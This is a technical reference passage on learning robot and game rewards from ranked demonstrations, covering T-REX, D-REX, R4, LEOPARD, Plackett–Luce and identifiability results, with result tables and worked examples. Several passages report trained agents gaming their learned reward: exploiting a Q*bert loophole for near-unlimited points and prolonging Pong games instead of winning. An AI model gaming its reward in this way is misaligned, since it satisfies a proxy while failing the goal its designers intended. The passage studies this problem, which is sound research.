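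The best Bradley–Terry fit to these pieces is about −1 per parcel and −3.1 per vase. A robot trained on this reward would stay at the depot, because each delivery would lower its reward. Fitting the same ranking to whole trips gives +1 per parcel and −3 per vase. Checking the reward learned from the pieces against the whole trips would reveal the problem, since it ranks C above A, while the expert ranked A above C.

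The whole-trip fit must satisfy the preference for A over C, which is the only evidence that parcels are good. In the fit to pieces, comparisons in which deliveries accompany broken vases outnumber that preference. Because no reward can satisfy all the contradictory labels, the weights don't grow without limit, so the largest-margin result no longer applies. The learned reward depends instead on what happens more often in higher-ranked trajectories. This works if good events become more frequent as the demonstrations improve, which is probably common when the demonstrations come from an agent that is gradually learning the task. It can also reward something that merely accompanies success, a problem called causal confusion.

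In most of the games, Brown and colleagues required the piece from the better demonstration to start no earlier than the piece from the worse one. Otherwise, the learner might compare the slow opening of a good demonstration with the more advanced stages of a bad one. The rule improved their results, and they note that it encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses.

That assumption fails when a player can lose ground. *SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) describes two lost games, one lost slightly less badly than the other. The timing rule can rank the end of the less bad defeat above the opening of the other game, when nothing had yet gone wrong. In long tasks, two pieces may also show different stages of the work, such as attacking and defending, so comparing them makes little sense.

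Crowley and colleagues instead compare whole trajectories, keeping one time step in 40 to reduce computation. They also require the reward to end a game above its starting level after a win and below it after a loss. They tested this on a simulated game of capture-the-flag between two teams of two boats. Their learned reward followed the true score much more closely than the reward from D-REX, a version of T-REX that generates its own ranking by adding noise to an imitation of the demonstrator. Their method had the advantage of discarding every pair whose label contradicted the game's score. They also ran three games with real boats, but those boats followed a policy copied from human demonstrations, so the games did not test how an agent trained on the learned reward would behave.

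Whole trajectories make it harder to work out which moments deserve the credit, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes, and preferences between shorter segments reduce that difficulty. This applies when people judge the segments themselves, but T-REX's segments take their ranking from the full trajectories they were cut from.

### Results on simulated robots

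The first experiments in 2019 used three simulated robots: the two-legged HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper, and the four-legged Ant. Each had to move forward as fast as possible without falling. Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward, saved its policy at regular intervals, and recorded one trajectory from each saved policy. They then gave T-REX only the worst of these trajectories, ranked by their true return.

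The table shows the distance travelled. The time-based ranking column comes from a separate test, in which the demonstrations were ranked by when the agent produced them, with later ones counted as better.

| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by true return | T-REX, ranked by time | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 199.1 |
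| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 182.2 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 182.2 |

Agents trained with T-REX travelled further than the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases. With nine poor demonstrations, the Hopper agent travelled nearly as far as one trained on the true reward. The exception was Ant with 40 demonstrations, where the agent covered barely an eighth of the best demonstration's distance. Across many trajectories, Brown and colleagues found a weaker correlation between learned and true returns for Ant than for the other two robots.

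When trained on the worst nine HalfCheetah demonstrations, which showed crawling, the T-REX agent also crawled, but faster. It did not learn to walk until the demonstrations included attempts at walking.

Ranking the demonstrations by time worked about as well as using the true ranking in most cases, and it needs no expert. However, the agent that produced the demonstrations was being trained on the true reward, so their order in time carried much of the same information as the true ranking.

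### Results on Atari games

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues recorded 12 full episodes played by partly trained agents and ranked them by game score. They later replaced this ranking with judgements from paid online workers.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by score | Accuracy of the workers' labels | T-REX, workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63.0% | 3,457 |
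| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88.1% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 79.6% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80.4% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 84.7% | 1,005 |

When demonstrations were ranked by game score, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four of them. It also beat two imitation methods in seven games. Each T-REX score is an average over 30 plays by the best of three trained agents, so a typical agent may have done worse.

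The scores are only a rough measure of whether T-REX learned the right goal. Pong counts as a success because −2 is better than −6, but the agent still lost on average. The learned reward was highest for long games without a clear winner, so the agent learned to prolong the game, which would have helped a weak player lose more slowly but is not what winning requires.

In Q*bert the learned reward matched the true score poorly, yet the agent scored 40 times as many points as the best demonstration. It had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed. A high score can therefore come from a trick that the learned reward happens to encourage. The agent scored nothing in Hero, where the player has to find a way through a maze, blow up walls and rescue people.

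In the racing game Enduro, the agent scored no points when its reward was learned from short pieces of demonstrations. Brown and colleagues instead trained the reward function on 2,000 pairs of whole races, keeping only every third to sixth frame.

The demonstrations in these tests were very poor, which made them easier to beat. Brown and colleagues compare T-REX with a 2018 method by Ibarz and colleagues, which used a few much better demonstrations and 3,400 comparisons made during training. T-REX scored higher in Breakout, with 221 against 85, but the older method did better in Enduro, with 1,200, and in Hero, with 35,000. T-REX's strength was that it needed little information, at most 66 comparisons.

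T-REX was also trained on demonstrations by human novices, with 12 games for each of five Atari titles, again ranked by score. It beat the best novice in Q*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It scored below the best novice in Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360) and Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600), both of which, like Hero, involve finding a way through a maze.

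### Wrong and human rankings

Nearly all of these runs simulate a perfect ranker. The computer sorted the demonstrations by the same score later used to judge the agent, so the rankings couldn't reflect a misunderstood goal, an overlooked mistake or a different preference. The results show that T-REX can often recover a useful reward from an accurate ranking, but they don't show that people provide accurate rankings.

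Brown and colleagues tested how much ranking error T-REX could tolerate by repeatedly swapping random neighbours in the ranking of the nine worst Hopper trajectories. Performance held up until about 15% of the pairs (five or six of 36) were in the wrong order. These swaps mostly misorder trajectories of similar quality, and the errors have no consistent direction. The test doesn't cover systematic errors, such as those made by a person who always overlooks the same fault.

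In the 2019 experiments, the online workers came closest to a human expert. They read a short description of the goal, watched two videos side by side and chose the better performance, or said they were not sure. Brown and colleagues collected six answers for each pair and used the most common one. They dropped ties and pairs for which most workers were unsure, leaving 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs.

The workers' labels agreed with the game's score between 63% and 88% of the time in seven of the games, and 58.6% of the time in Enduro. With these labels, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, but not in Enduro, Hero or Pong. It succeeded in Beam Rider with 37% of the labels wrong, far more than it could tolerate in Hopper, so the share of wrong labels alone doesn't predict whether the method will work. In Q*bert, T-REX scored twice as many points with the workers' labels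 as with the perfect ranking. Both figures come from the best of three agents, so the difference may be due to luck in training rather than better labels.

### Later tests and the method in 2026

More recent comparisons have had mixed results. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) used T-REX as a baseline on five simulated control tasks, each with 100 demonstrations from a partly trained agent. Shah and colleagues tested the original T-REX and a version that learned weights for hand-chosen features, such as the angle of a lunar lander. They also tested both versions on landings by human players. The table gives true returns.

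| Task | Average held-out demonstration | Best demonstration | Original T-REX | T-REX with chosen features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 116 | 194 | 199 | 199 |
| Lunar lander | 113 | 284 | −171 | 195 |
| Hopper | 858 | 3,441 | 1,335 | 2,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,483 | 1,017 | 1,535 |
| Walker | 891 | 4,293 | 20 | 90 |
| Lunar lander, human players | 173 | 303 | −569 | −310 |

The original version beat the average demonstration in three of the five tasks with computer-generated demonstrations, but beat the best only in pole balancing. Some of the demonstrations were good, so the best was harder to beat than in 2019. Choosing the features by hand helped considerably. When the demonstrations were human landings, both versions did much worse than the players, as did the other established methods in the comparison.

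Even in pole balancing, where T-REX succeeded in keeping the pole upright, the agent moved the cart from side to side much more than the demonstrators had. Shah and colleagues attribute this to optimising a single learned score, which can improve one aspect of the behaviour at the expense of others. They were promoting a rival method and did not tune any of the methods much, so their figures may understate what T-REX can do.

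The results look better when the agent stays close to recorded behaviour. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) used T-REX to label a large set of recorded behaviour with rewards, then trained an agent only on those recordings and penalised actions that differed from them. Over twelve robot datasets and a 3D video game, the agents reached a total score of 1,051.9, compared with 1,026.4 for agents trained on the true reward and 317.7 for agents trained on random rewards.

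The small lead over the true reward is partly due to selection. Sestini and colleagues ranked 100%, 50%, 10% or 5% of the trajectories, and the total uses whichever share worked best for each robot dataset. When the same share is used for all twelve robot datasets, the totals are between 960 and 987, just below the 992 for the true reward. That is still a strong result, especially since ranking 5% of the trajectories worked about as well as ranking them all. However, the rankings again came from the true score, and Sestini and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

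An agent that practises freely can reach states that no demonstration contains, where the learned reward may be wrong. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) describes this as a weakness of both T-REX and D-REX, because they learn the reward once and never update it. It also lists T-REX's need for an expert's rankings as a disadvantage.

Learning from compared trajectories has spread to much larger models. *Robometer* (2026) presents a general reward model for robots that takes videos and a written instruction as input. Its designers replaced the Bradley–Terry loss, which scores each video separately, with a network that processes both videos together before predicting the preference. This raised the model's trajectory-ranking score on unfamiliar data from 0.325 to 0.655. The model also predicts the robot's progress frame by frame.

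Tests with real people remain scarce. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed preference-based algorithms had been tested with people other than their authors. Kharyal and colleagues had eight participants rate trajectories from two simulated robot tasks, and treated the ratings as ranks. The resulting agents did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings, even though participants often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar true returns.

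## Choosing the demonstrations, the form of the ranking and the fitting rule

Learning a reward from a ranking requires choosing which demonstrations to show the expert, what form the ranking should take, and which rule will turn the ranking into a reward. Each choice can change the learned reward, even if the expert makes no mistakes.

### Which attempts to show

The demonstrations should vary in quality, and the best of them should show the kind of behaviour the expert wants, since T-REX could not teach HalfCheetah to walk from demonstrations of crawling. Poor demonstrations help by covering situations that skilled people avoid. Castro and colleagues relied on them when they tried to learn good driving routes from taxi drivers in Hangzhou, China. The best drivers' trips were unlikely to cover the whole road network, and adding weaker drivers' trips extended the coverage to a much larger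 part of the city.

Even when the attempts vary, two reward functions can explain the ranking equally well. Suppose the delivery robot stops for five minutes to sweep up after each vase it breaks, and all trips otherwise take the same time. A penalty of 3 per vase then produces the same differences in return as a penalty of 0.6 per minute. A robot trained on the second reward would learn to break vases and drive on without sweeping. The expert could distinguish the two rewards by comparing a slow trip that breaks nothing with a quick trip that breaks a vase and leaves the pieces on the floor.

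*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) builds on the standard condition that a learner can recover the weights of k features only if the differences between the compared trajectories point in k independent directions. Since m trajectories have at most m − 1 independent differences, the learner needs at least k + 1 trajectories. If the expert ranks whole demonstrations, the twelve that T-REX received for each Atari game are therefore enough to recover the weights of at most eleven features. A neural network applied to the screen image has thousands of inputs, so much of what it learns depends on the fitting rule and the network's design.

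### Pairs and full orders

The simplest question to ask an expert is which of two attempts is better. The Bradley–Terry model is easy to fit to the answers, but each answer carries at most one bit of information. An expert who ranks several attempts answers many such questions at once.

The usual model for a full order is Plackett–Luce, which describes the ranking as a series of choices. The expert picks the best attempt of all, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three trajectories, with ≻ meaning "is better than", the probability is

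P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂ ≻ τ₃) = [exp J(τ₁) / (exp J(τ₁) + exp J(τ₂) + exp J(τ₃))] × [exp J(τ₂) / (exp J(τ₂) + exp J(τ₃))].

Trips A, C and B from the delivery example have returns of 3, 2 and 1 if the reward is 1 for a parcel and −3 for a vase. The expert picks A first with probability 20.1/30.2, or 67%, and then picks C over B with probability 7.4/10.1, or 73%. The order A, C, B therefore has probability 49%, and the reverse order has probability 2%.

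Plackett–Luce is the same as Bradley–Terry for two trajectories, but for three or more it differs from a model in which the expert judges each pair independently. Independent judgements can form a circle, with A above C, C above B and B above A. In this three-trajectory example, such circles have a total probability of 13%. A ranking cannot contain a circle, so Plackett–Luce divides all the probability among the six possible orders. This suits an expert who actually sorts the trajectories. When people judge pairs separately, circular answers can be a sign that they are unsure or are switching between criteria, and asking for a single order hides this.

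### Tiers and ratings

Fully ranking forty similar attempts is tedious, and much of the order in the middle would be guesswork. The expert can instead sort them into a few tiers and leave each tier unordered. How much information this loses depends on where the boundaries fall. If the expert calls trips A and C good and trips B and D bad, the ranking no longer compares A with C, which was the only evidence that parcels are worth delivering.

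Castro and colleagues developed a method for demonstrators ranked in tiers in 2011 and published it in 2019. It looks for feature weights that place every demonstrator in a higher tier above every demonstrator in a lower one, and it maximises the total gap between neighbouring tiers. The method allows a demonstrator to fall on the wrong side of a gap but adds a penalty, and a large penalty suggests that the demonstrator is in the wrong tier. When they used the method to learn driving routes, the ranking often misplaced drivers, and removing the worst cases greatly improved the results.

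Castro and colleagues also used the method to study how taxi drivers find passengers. They had a year of GPS records from 5,000 taxis, ranked drivers by the share of the day they spent without a passenger, and put ten taxis in each of three tiers. The reward had one weight for each direction of 2,203 road segments, or 4,406 weights. The resulting map gave high values to bus stations, hospitals and the airport, although the best drivers did not spend much time at the airport. These results are plausible, but they did not test whether drivers who followed the map found passengers sooner. Some drivers may also have ranked highly because they started their shifts in better places, rather than because they had a good strategy.

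With a rating scale, the expert also sorts trajectories into tiers, but judges them one at a time. The expert can mark two as equally bad, whereas a comparison shows only which is better. The R4 method, which Kharyal and colleagues tested in 2026, uses only the order of the ratings. At each training step, it draws one trajectory from every rating class, ranks the trajectories by predicted return, and compares these ranks with the ratings. If three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss, called the ranking mean squared error, is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67.

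Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so gradient descent can't use them. R4 therefore uses "soft" ranks, which change smoothly with the returns. For example, returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 might have soft ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5 instead of 1, 0 and 2.

An earlier method from 2024 gave each rating class a fixed interval of returns and pulled each trajectory's predicted return towards the middle of its interval. This can exclude the true reward, because trajectories with the same rating may have quite different returns. Kharyal and colleagues prove that the loss in their method, R4, is lowest for exactly those rewards that give every higher-rated trajectory a higher return than every lower-rated one. The proof assumes that the ratings contain no errors, that the learner can represent the true reward, and that the soft ranks are accurate enough. Under these assumptions, R4 uses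 all the information in the order, but it has no basis for choosing among the rewards that fit.

With simulated ratings of a fixed set of trajectories, agents trained with R4 learned faster or reached higher returns than those trained with the 2024 method on all three robot tasks. In a second test, where feedback arrived as the agent practised, R4 reached higher final returns than the 2024 method and three preference-based methods in four of six tasks. Every method received the same number of answers, so a person would have had to watch twice as many trajectories for the preference-based methods.

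R4 also beat the 2024 method in the study with eight human participants, who chose their own scales. These had four to twelve classes, and some participants put only one trajectory in a class. When scales differ this much, the order of each person's ratings is safer to use than the numbers.

Whether people rank more consistently than they rate is still unclear. Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that people in some domains gave comparisons more easily than scores, but Kharyal and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people experienced less mental effort and more success when they gave ratings. Kharyal and colleagues' own participants put the overall workload of rating at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but made no comparisons. These findings are about effort and success rather than consistency, and a person can find a task easy and still answer differently the next day. A practitioner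 could check consistency directly by asking the expert to rank and rate the same few attempts twice, some days apart.

### Mixing demonstrations, failures and preferences

An expert may have a few good demonstrations, some recorded failures and opinions about what the agent is doing now. Together they form a *partial order*, in which some attempts rank above others but many pairs have no order. LEOPARD, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns from partial orders. (Its first author is a different Brown from the one who designed T-REX.) For each trajectory τ, it calculates the probability that the expert would choose τ from a set containing τ and everything ranked below it:

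exp(β J(τ)) / (exp(β J(τ)) + Σ exp(β J(τ′))), summed over all τ′ ranked below τ.

The number β represents how reliable the feedback is. For a full ranking, multiplying these probabilities gives the Plackett–Luce model. LEOPARD ranks good demonstrations above everything the agent does, and failed ones below. Because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns, LEOPARD alternates between training the agent and refitting the reward.

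Under this rule, each good demonstration must individually receive a higher reward than the agent's own attempts. Suppose a robot only lies still, and the expert demonstrates crawling and walking, with walking ranked higher. If the two demonstrations only had to beat lying still as a group, the learned reward could be lower for crawling than for lying still, as long as it was high enough for walking to make up the difference. The robot would then avoid crawling and might never discover walking. Brown and colleagues describe an abstract version of this failure and show that a low LEOPARD loss rules it out.

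They tested several mixtures of feedback on four simulated tasks. A program that knew the true reward supplied all the feedback. For HalfCheetah, the options included 512 preferences, eight good demonstrations, or 256 preferences with four good demonstrations. The table shows the average true return over 16 runs.

| Feedback | HalfCheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
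| Preferences | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Preferences and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Good demonstrations and failures | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Preferences combined with good demonstrations worked fairly well across the tasks. Replacing half of the good demonstrations with failed ones sharply reduced returns in HalfCheetah and Ant, but appeared to help in Cliff Walking, where an agent must cross a grid without stepping off a cliff. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, and the Cliff Walking averages exclude a few runs with extreme losses. The results suggest that failed demonstrations are most useful when there is a specific danger to avoid, and are a poor substitute for good demonstrations.

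LEOPARD also did much better than two older methods of combining preferences and demonstrations. In HalfCheetah, the better of the two reached 1,540. LEOPARD had more information than either, because neither older method could use the ranking of the demonstrations.

*A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) used a simpler rule to combine expert demonstrations with preferences and automatically generated rankings. For each ranked pair, the learner pushes the rewards in the worse behaviour towards 0 and those in the better one towards a chosen number k. If an expert ranks three behaviours that visit different states, the middle one is better in one pair and worse in another, so its reward settles at k/2. The rule produces this equal spacing even if the expert thinks the top two are almost equally good. The method still learned to turn a pen in a robot hand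 from a few recordings that did not include the actions, which earlier methods for such recordings had failed to do.

### "Equal" and "not comparable"

Many systems discard a comparison when the expert doesn't pick a winner, but such an answer can be very informative. If the expert says that trips C and E are equally good, the penalty for a broken vase must be about equal to the reward for four parcels. A preference for one trip would show only whether the penalty is larger or smaller than that.

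"Not comparable" has a different meaning. One trip may be fast and another careful, and the expert may refuse to trade speed against care. The model of Drago and colleagues has a separate return for each of d objectives and allows four answers. If δ is the list of differences between the two trajectories' returns, each answer has a score:

- **Better:** half the sum of the differences in δ.
- **Worse:** minus half that sum.
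- **Equal:** a constant a.
- **Not comparable:** c√d times the standard deviation of δ, plus a constant b.

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. Suppose E is 4 points better than C for parcels and 3.5 points worse for vases, and that a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1. The four scores are 0.25, −0.25, 1 and 5.3, so the model predicts "not comparable" with 98% probability. A Bradley–Terry model uses only the total advantage of 0.5 and would predict a 62% chance that the expert prefers E.

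The extra answers make learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that no reasonable model of this kind gives a convex fitting problem when there are two or more objectives, so training can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best. With k features, their conditions for recovering the objectives also require at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct feature differences, which is 55 for ten features.

Even unlimited data of this kind determine only part of the goal. The learner can recover the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, it can also recover how they differ, but not the scale of the conflict or which objective is which. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives can fit the data equally well. Only proofs and a small grid example support the model, so it isn't yet clear whether people would use the fourth answer as the model assumes.

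### One ranking under several fitting rules

The fitting rule still matters after the demonstrations and the answers are fixed. The delivery ranking A, C, B, D shows only that parcels are good and that a vase costs more than two of them. This reference's own calculation gives the following results for that ranking:

- **Plackett–Luce:** after long training, it approaches the same cost of three parcels per vase as Bradley–Terry.
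- **Ranking mean squared error:** with exact ranks, the loss reaches zero as soon as the order is right. Any cost above two parcels fits equally well, and the result depends on where training starts.
- **Largest total gap between tiers:** a parcel is worth nothing. With one trip per tier and no errors allowed, the gaps add up to the difference between A and D, and that difference is largest when only vases count.

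A robot with the last reward would have no reason to leave the depot. The error penalty that Castro and colleagues used in their experiments gives an even worse result, with a negative value for parcels and C ranked above A. Maximising the smallest gap instead of the total restores the penalty of three parcels per vase. Before training an agent, a practitioner can fit the same ranking with two or three rules, see where the learned rewards differ, and ask the expert about those differences.

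### Rankings without an expert

Rankings take up an expert's time, so some methods generate an order automatically. In 2019, Brown and colleagues introduced D-REX, short for Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation, which starts from unranked demonstrations:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrator, a technique called behavioural cloning.
2. Make the copy choose random actions some of the time, with a share of random actions that ranges from almost none to all of them.
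3. Rank attempts with less randomness above attempts with more.
4. Fit a reward to this ranking with T-REX and train an agent on it.

The experiments used one demonstration for each robot and ten for each game, all from partly trained agents. D-REX turned them into 100 ranked trajectories per task. The table shows true returns, and the D-REX figures come from the best of three trained agents.

| Task | Best demonstration | Copy of the demonstrator | D-REX |
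|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | −116 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | 9 | −10 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. The Hopper returns varied enormously between attempts, and the Q*bert agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. In Pong, D-REX failed to beat even an agent that earned a point for every moment it stayed in the game.

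D-REX replaces the expert's judgement with the assumptions that the demonstrator does better than chance and that more noise makes behaviour worse. Average scores fell almost steadily as Brown and colleagues added noise, but noise can also disrupt behaviour that the expert dislikes. If a demonstrator bumps the door sill in the same way on every coffee trip, a noisier copy may bump it less often, and the learner will then associate the bump with higher reward. An expert's ranking could correct this error, but D-REX has no information that would identify the bump as a fault.

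Order in time can also replace an expert's ranking. The T-REX tests, for example, ranked demonstrations by when a learning agent produced them. *Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) ranks the frames within a single video, treating each later frame as better than the earlier ones. It fits a score u to every frame with the Bradley–Terry model, then converts u into the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) that the frame shows progress since the start.

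This approach assumes that the demonstration is optimal and never moves away from the goal. That may be reasonable for pushing a block to a target, but it is a problem if the robot has to open a drawer, take something out and close the drawer again, because the first and last frames may look almost the same.

The scores are also unreliable in situations that never appear in the successful videos. Yang and colleagues therefore train a second network to tell the expert's frames from the agent's, and give more reward to frames that resemble the expert's. This keeps the agent close to the demonstrations, so the method is meant to match the expert rather than surpass them. They applied it to tabletop tasks in simulation and on a real robot arm.

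Burke and others used ranking by time for ultrasound scanning in 2020. An operator has to search for a good view, and the image can get worse before it gets better, so time is at best an uncertain indicator of quality.

### Declared limits and the three-action counterexample

Kim and colleagues replace the ranking with a declared limit ε on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. The learner keeps a candidate reward r only if every demonstrator satisfies

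(best possible return under r) − (demonstrator's return under r) ≤ ε.

The rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1. Otherwise, any reward could pass the test if multiplied by a small enough number.

Limits on what demonstrators can do help in learning a reward function even when no demonstrator is better than another. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model on examples from five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools. The model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool 64% of the time when trained on one demonstrator and 75% when trained on all five. A maximum entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

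The limits have to be fairly accurate, because a limit that is too low may make the learner discard the true reward, and one that is too high leaves many wrong rewards. A constant reward always satisfies the limits. Among the remaining rewards, Kim and colleagues choose the one that best separates the demonstrators from a much worse policy. Someone who can rank attempts but not score them will also struggle to set a limit, since it is a number on the scale of the unknown reward. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with high limits and gradually lowering them. They show how to add comparisons as further constraints, so a learner can use limits and a ranking together.

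A calculation shows what goes wrong in their three-action example, where correct comparisons lead to the wrong action. Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the rewards for the three actions, with true values of 1, 0 and 0. The best demonstrator always takes action 1, the worst always takes action 3, and two middle ones take action 1 a small share ρ of the time and otherwise take action 2. Three comparisons place the others above the worst one. The Bradley–Terry fit maximises

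2 log σ(ρr₁ + (1 − ρ)r₂ − r₃) + log σ(r₁ − r₃),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Giving any reward to action 3 only makes the fit worse, so r₃ = 0. The other two rewards add up to 1 and can be written as r₁ = t and r₂ = 1 − t. For ρ = 0.01, the slope of the expression is −0.03 at t = 0 and falls steadily to −0.71 at t = 1. The best fit is therefore t = 0, which gives all the reward to action 2.

None of the three comparisons is between the best demonstrator and a middle one, although a full ranking would include both of those pairs. This reference's own calculation adds them, which contributes another

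2 log σ((1 − ρ)(r₁ − r₂)).

The reward for action 3 is still zero, because moving reward from action 3 to action 1 improves every term. The slope is now positive everywhere and is still about +0.37 at t = 1, so the best fit correctly gives all the reward to action 1. Adding only one of the two missing comparisons gives about 0.89 to action 1 and 0.11 to action 2, which also makes action 1 the best choice.

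The repair doesn't work for every dataset. With six copies of the worst demonstrator instead of one, the same calculation gives action 2 more reward than action 1, even though the ranking is complete and correct. This dataset has 18 comparisons with the worst demonstrators and only two between the best and the middle ones. The error again arises because the rewards must add up to 1. Without that requirement, a fit to the complete ranking would have to score action 1 above action 2.

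The original example also gives the two methods different information. Kim and colleagues' method receives a limit of zero for the best demonstrator, so the learner knows that this demonstrator is optimal. The three comparisons show only that the best demonstrator is better than the worst.

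## What even a complete ranking leaves undetermined

So far the learner has had a limited number of comparisons, and the fitting rule has determined whatever they did not. But even with unlimited data from an expert who ranks exactly as the learner assumes, several reward functions can fit equally well. Some differences between them never affect what a robot does. With others, learning the wrong function would lead the robot to take a bad gamble or to misbehave in a new building.

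### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a source of data as a function f that maps each reward function r to the data an expert with that reward would produce, such as a ranking or a set of demonstrations. The learner observes f(r\*), where r\* is the true reward, so it can end up with any r̂ for which f(r̂) = f(r\*). Rewards that produce the same data form a group, and no amount of data from that source shows which member of the group is the true one.

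The learned reward also has a use, such as finding the best policy, which they write as a second function g. The ambiguity is harmless if

f(r₁) = f(r₂) implies g(r₁) = g(r₂), for all rewards r₁ and r₂,

because every reward in a group then leads to the same decision.

In the delivery example, the ranking A, C, B, D is consistent with a penalty of either 3 or 6 parcels per vase. This ambiguity is harmless if the robot only chooses among those four trips, but not if it can also break a vase to deliver four more parcels. No program can determine the true penalty from the ranking alone, because both penalties produce the same ranking.

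### Changes that leave the best policy alone

The best-known harmless change is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It applies to rewards that depend on a whole step, meaning the state s, the action a and the next state s′. Every state gets a number h(s), called its potential, which must be 0 once the task has ended. The new reward is

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ h(s′) − h(s).

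Suppose the coffee robot can reach the desk through the hall or across the terrace, and γ = 0.9. The hall has a potential of 10, and every other place has 0.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Hall to desk | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Kitchen to terrace | 2 | 2 |
| Terrace to desk | 5 | 5 |

The trip through the hall has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original reward and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 under the shaped one. The terrace trip has a return of 6.5 under both. The hall's potential cancels because the robot gains 9 on entering the hall and loses 10 one step later, which discounting reduces to 9. In general, every potential cancels except that of the starting state, which lowers the return of all trajectories from that state by the same amount.

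The shaped reward produces the right behaviour but misrepresents the goal. Anyone reading it would conclude that the expert wants the robot to enter the hall and doesn't care whether the coffee arrives.

*Positive scaling*, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number, is also harmless. So is changing the reward for steps the robot can never take, such as driving off a roof it cannot reach. None of these changes affects which policy is best, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same.

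If the robot only needs the best policy, much larger changes to the reward are also harmless. For example, the size of the penalty for a mistake doesn't matter if the best policy never makes that mistake. But training often stops short of the best policy, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the order of all policies may be prudent.

A reward with only a few features may not allow shaping. The coffee example has four unknown rewards, one for each step, but only two trips to compare. Drago and colleagues show that noisy comparisons leave no further ambiguity about the weights if the compared trajectories differ in enough independent directions and the expert has a single objective. This result assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features.

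### What each kind of comparison determines

Skalse and colleagues prove five results about comparisons. In two, the expert makes errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model, with each return multiplied by a reliability β that the learner knows. In two others, the expert makes no errors, so τ₁ ≺ τ₂ exactly when J(τ₁) < J(τ₂). In the last, the expert compares *lotteries*, gambles that produce one trajectory or another with known probabilities, and prefers the one with the higher average return.

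| Theorem | What the expert compares | Errors | Rewards that fit equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | Fragments of trajectories | Bradley–Terry | only r |
| 3.9 | Whole trajectories | Bradley–Terry | r + γh(s′) − h(s) |
| 3.10 | Fragments of trajectories | None | at least c·r, at most m(r) |
| 3.11 | Whole trajectories | None | at least c·r + γh(s′) − h(s) |
| 3.12 | Lotteries over whole trajectories | None | c·r + γh(s′) − h(s) |

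In the table, c is any positive number, h is any potential function with the same value at every starting state, and m is any increasing function with m(0) = 0. In every row, the rewards of steps that cannot appear in the data can also take any value. "At least" means that in some environments more reward functions fit the data.

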